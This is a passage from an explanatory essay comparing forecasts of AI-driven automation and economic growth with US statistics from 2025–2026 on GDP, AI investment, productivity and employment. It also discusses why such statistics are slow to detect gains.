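Ege Erdil disagrees mainly about whether better software alone can bring such a leap. In the debate Patel hosted in November, Erdil said it would require about ten years of progress in six months without more chips or real-world data. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in that, and still expects full automation only around 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that AI's need for large amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly.

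These forecasts are about what AI can do, so they can't be compared directly with economists' forecasts of growth. Patel expects roughly what the survey calls rapid progress by 2030, at least in cognitive work. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance. They also doubt that extremely capable AI would change the economy that much. If they came to share Patel's view of AI but kept their other answers, they would still forecast growth of only about 3.5 percent.

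When AI will take over work is a separate question from how much growth would follow. Erdil expects AI to take over work later than Patel does, but in the 2023 review he and Besiroglu argued that widespread automation could plausibly bring growth of 30 percent a year. Most economists in the survey expected far less growth, even from much earlier automation. The forecasts differ because in Erdil and Besiroglu's models, once machines can do a job, the economy can build more of them, whereas the economists emphasise how long it takes to build the machines and reorganise around them.

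In the podcast about 2040, Epoch AI's researchers discussed a forecast of 10 percent annual growth by 2035. They joked that economists would call it insanely high and people in AI insanely low. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of this decade.

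According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, many people recently shortened their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, and he worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Forecasters who change their minds after reading the same report provide much less evidence than the same number who reach a conclusion independently.

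AI researchers as a group have given far later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the latest large survey available in early 2026, their median date was 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The review attributes the 69-year gap partly to the time it takes to deploy AI. However, respondents were told to consider whether machines could do each occupation, regardless of whether anyone used them. The gap therefore probably arises mostly because people answer differently when asked about tasks instead of occupations. The survey also predates most of the progress that changed Patel's mind.

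### What American statistics show

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so output grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months.

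One strong quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Output grew at a rate of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and about 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Growth over the latest four quarters averaged 2.2 percent, slightly below the 2.4 percent average of the five years to 2025. Estimates put growth in the final quarter of 2026 at about 2.9 percent, according to Chinn (2026) in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*.

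The figures also change a good deal after publication. The bureau first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent and later raised it to 4.3 percent. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the increase in investment came mainly from new estimates of software prices. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by prices, so if they conclude that software was 5 percent cheaper than they had thought, the same spending counts as about 5 percent more software.

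AI is most visible in the investment figures. The table gives third-quarter growth at annual rates. The figures for computers, software, research and housing come from the first estimate, as reported in Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The others are revised figures from Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026).

| Type of spending | Annual rate of growth |
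|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 4.2% |
| Business equipment of all kinds | 21.8% |
| Computers and other information-processing equipment | 37.4% |
| Software | 9.6% |
| Research and development | 7.5% |
| Housing | −3.3% |

This boom comes from building AI, so at first it would look the same whether or not the AI turned out to be useful. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if nobody ever rents its chips. Imported chips don't add to US output, because they are another country's output. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that a surge in imports of chips and other AI goods held growth back, and that data centres crowded out home building.

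Investment also raises growth only while it is increasing. If spending on AI rises from 2 to 3 percent of GDP in one year and half of it goes on imports, growth is half a point higher that year. If spending then stays at 3 percent of GDP, it adds almost nothing to growth in later years. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Dwarkesh Patel that AI infrastructure accounted for most American growth at the end of 2025. The economy hardly grew that quarter, so even a modest amount of construction could have accounted for most of the growth.

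The gains from using AI should appear in productivity instead. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate was near the bottom of its range over the past two years, and compares with an average of about 1.9 percent from 1988 to 2022. These figures are consistent with some benefit from AI but show no broad acceleration. Extra equipment may also account for part of any increase.

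The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI.

A moderate acceleration would take years to show up in ordinary productivity statistics. Suppose growth in output per hour varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year for unrelated reasons. The average of n years then has a typical error of 1.5/√n points. If AI raised growth by 1 point, the increase would be twice that error only after nine years of data. An increase of 3 points would reach that threshold after one year.

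The statistics can also miss gains in quality. If an AI subscription costs the same as last year but does twice as much, real output should rise, but measured output won't unless statisticians adjust the price for the improvement. Statisticians also measure an AI company's research largely by its cost, so if better AI let a laboratory make ten times as many discoveries on the same budget, measured output would hardly change until somebody used the discoveries.
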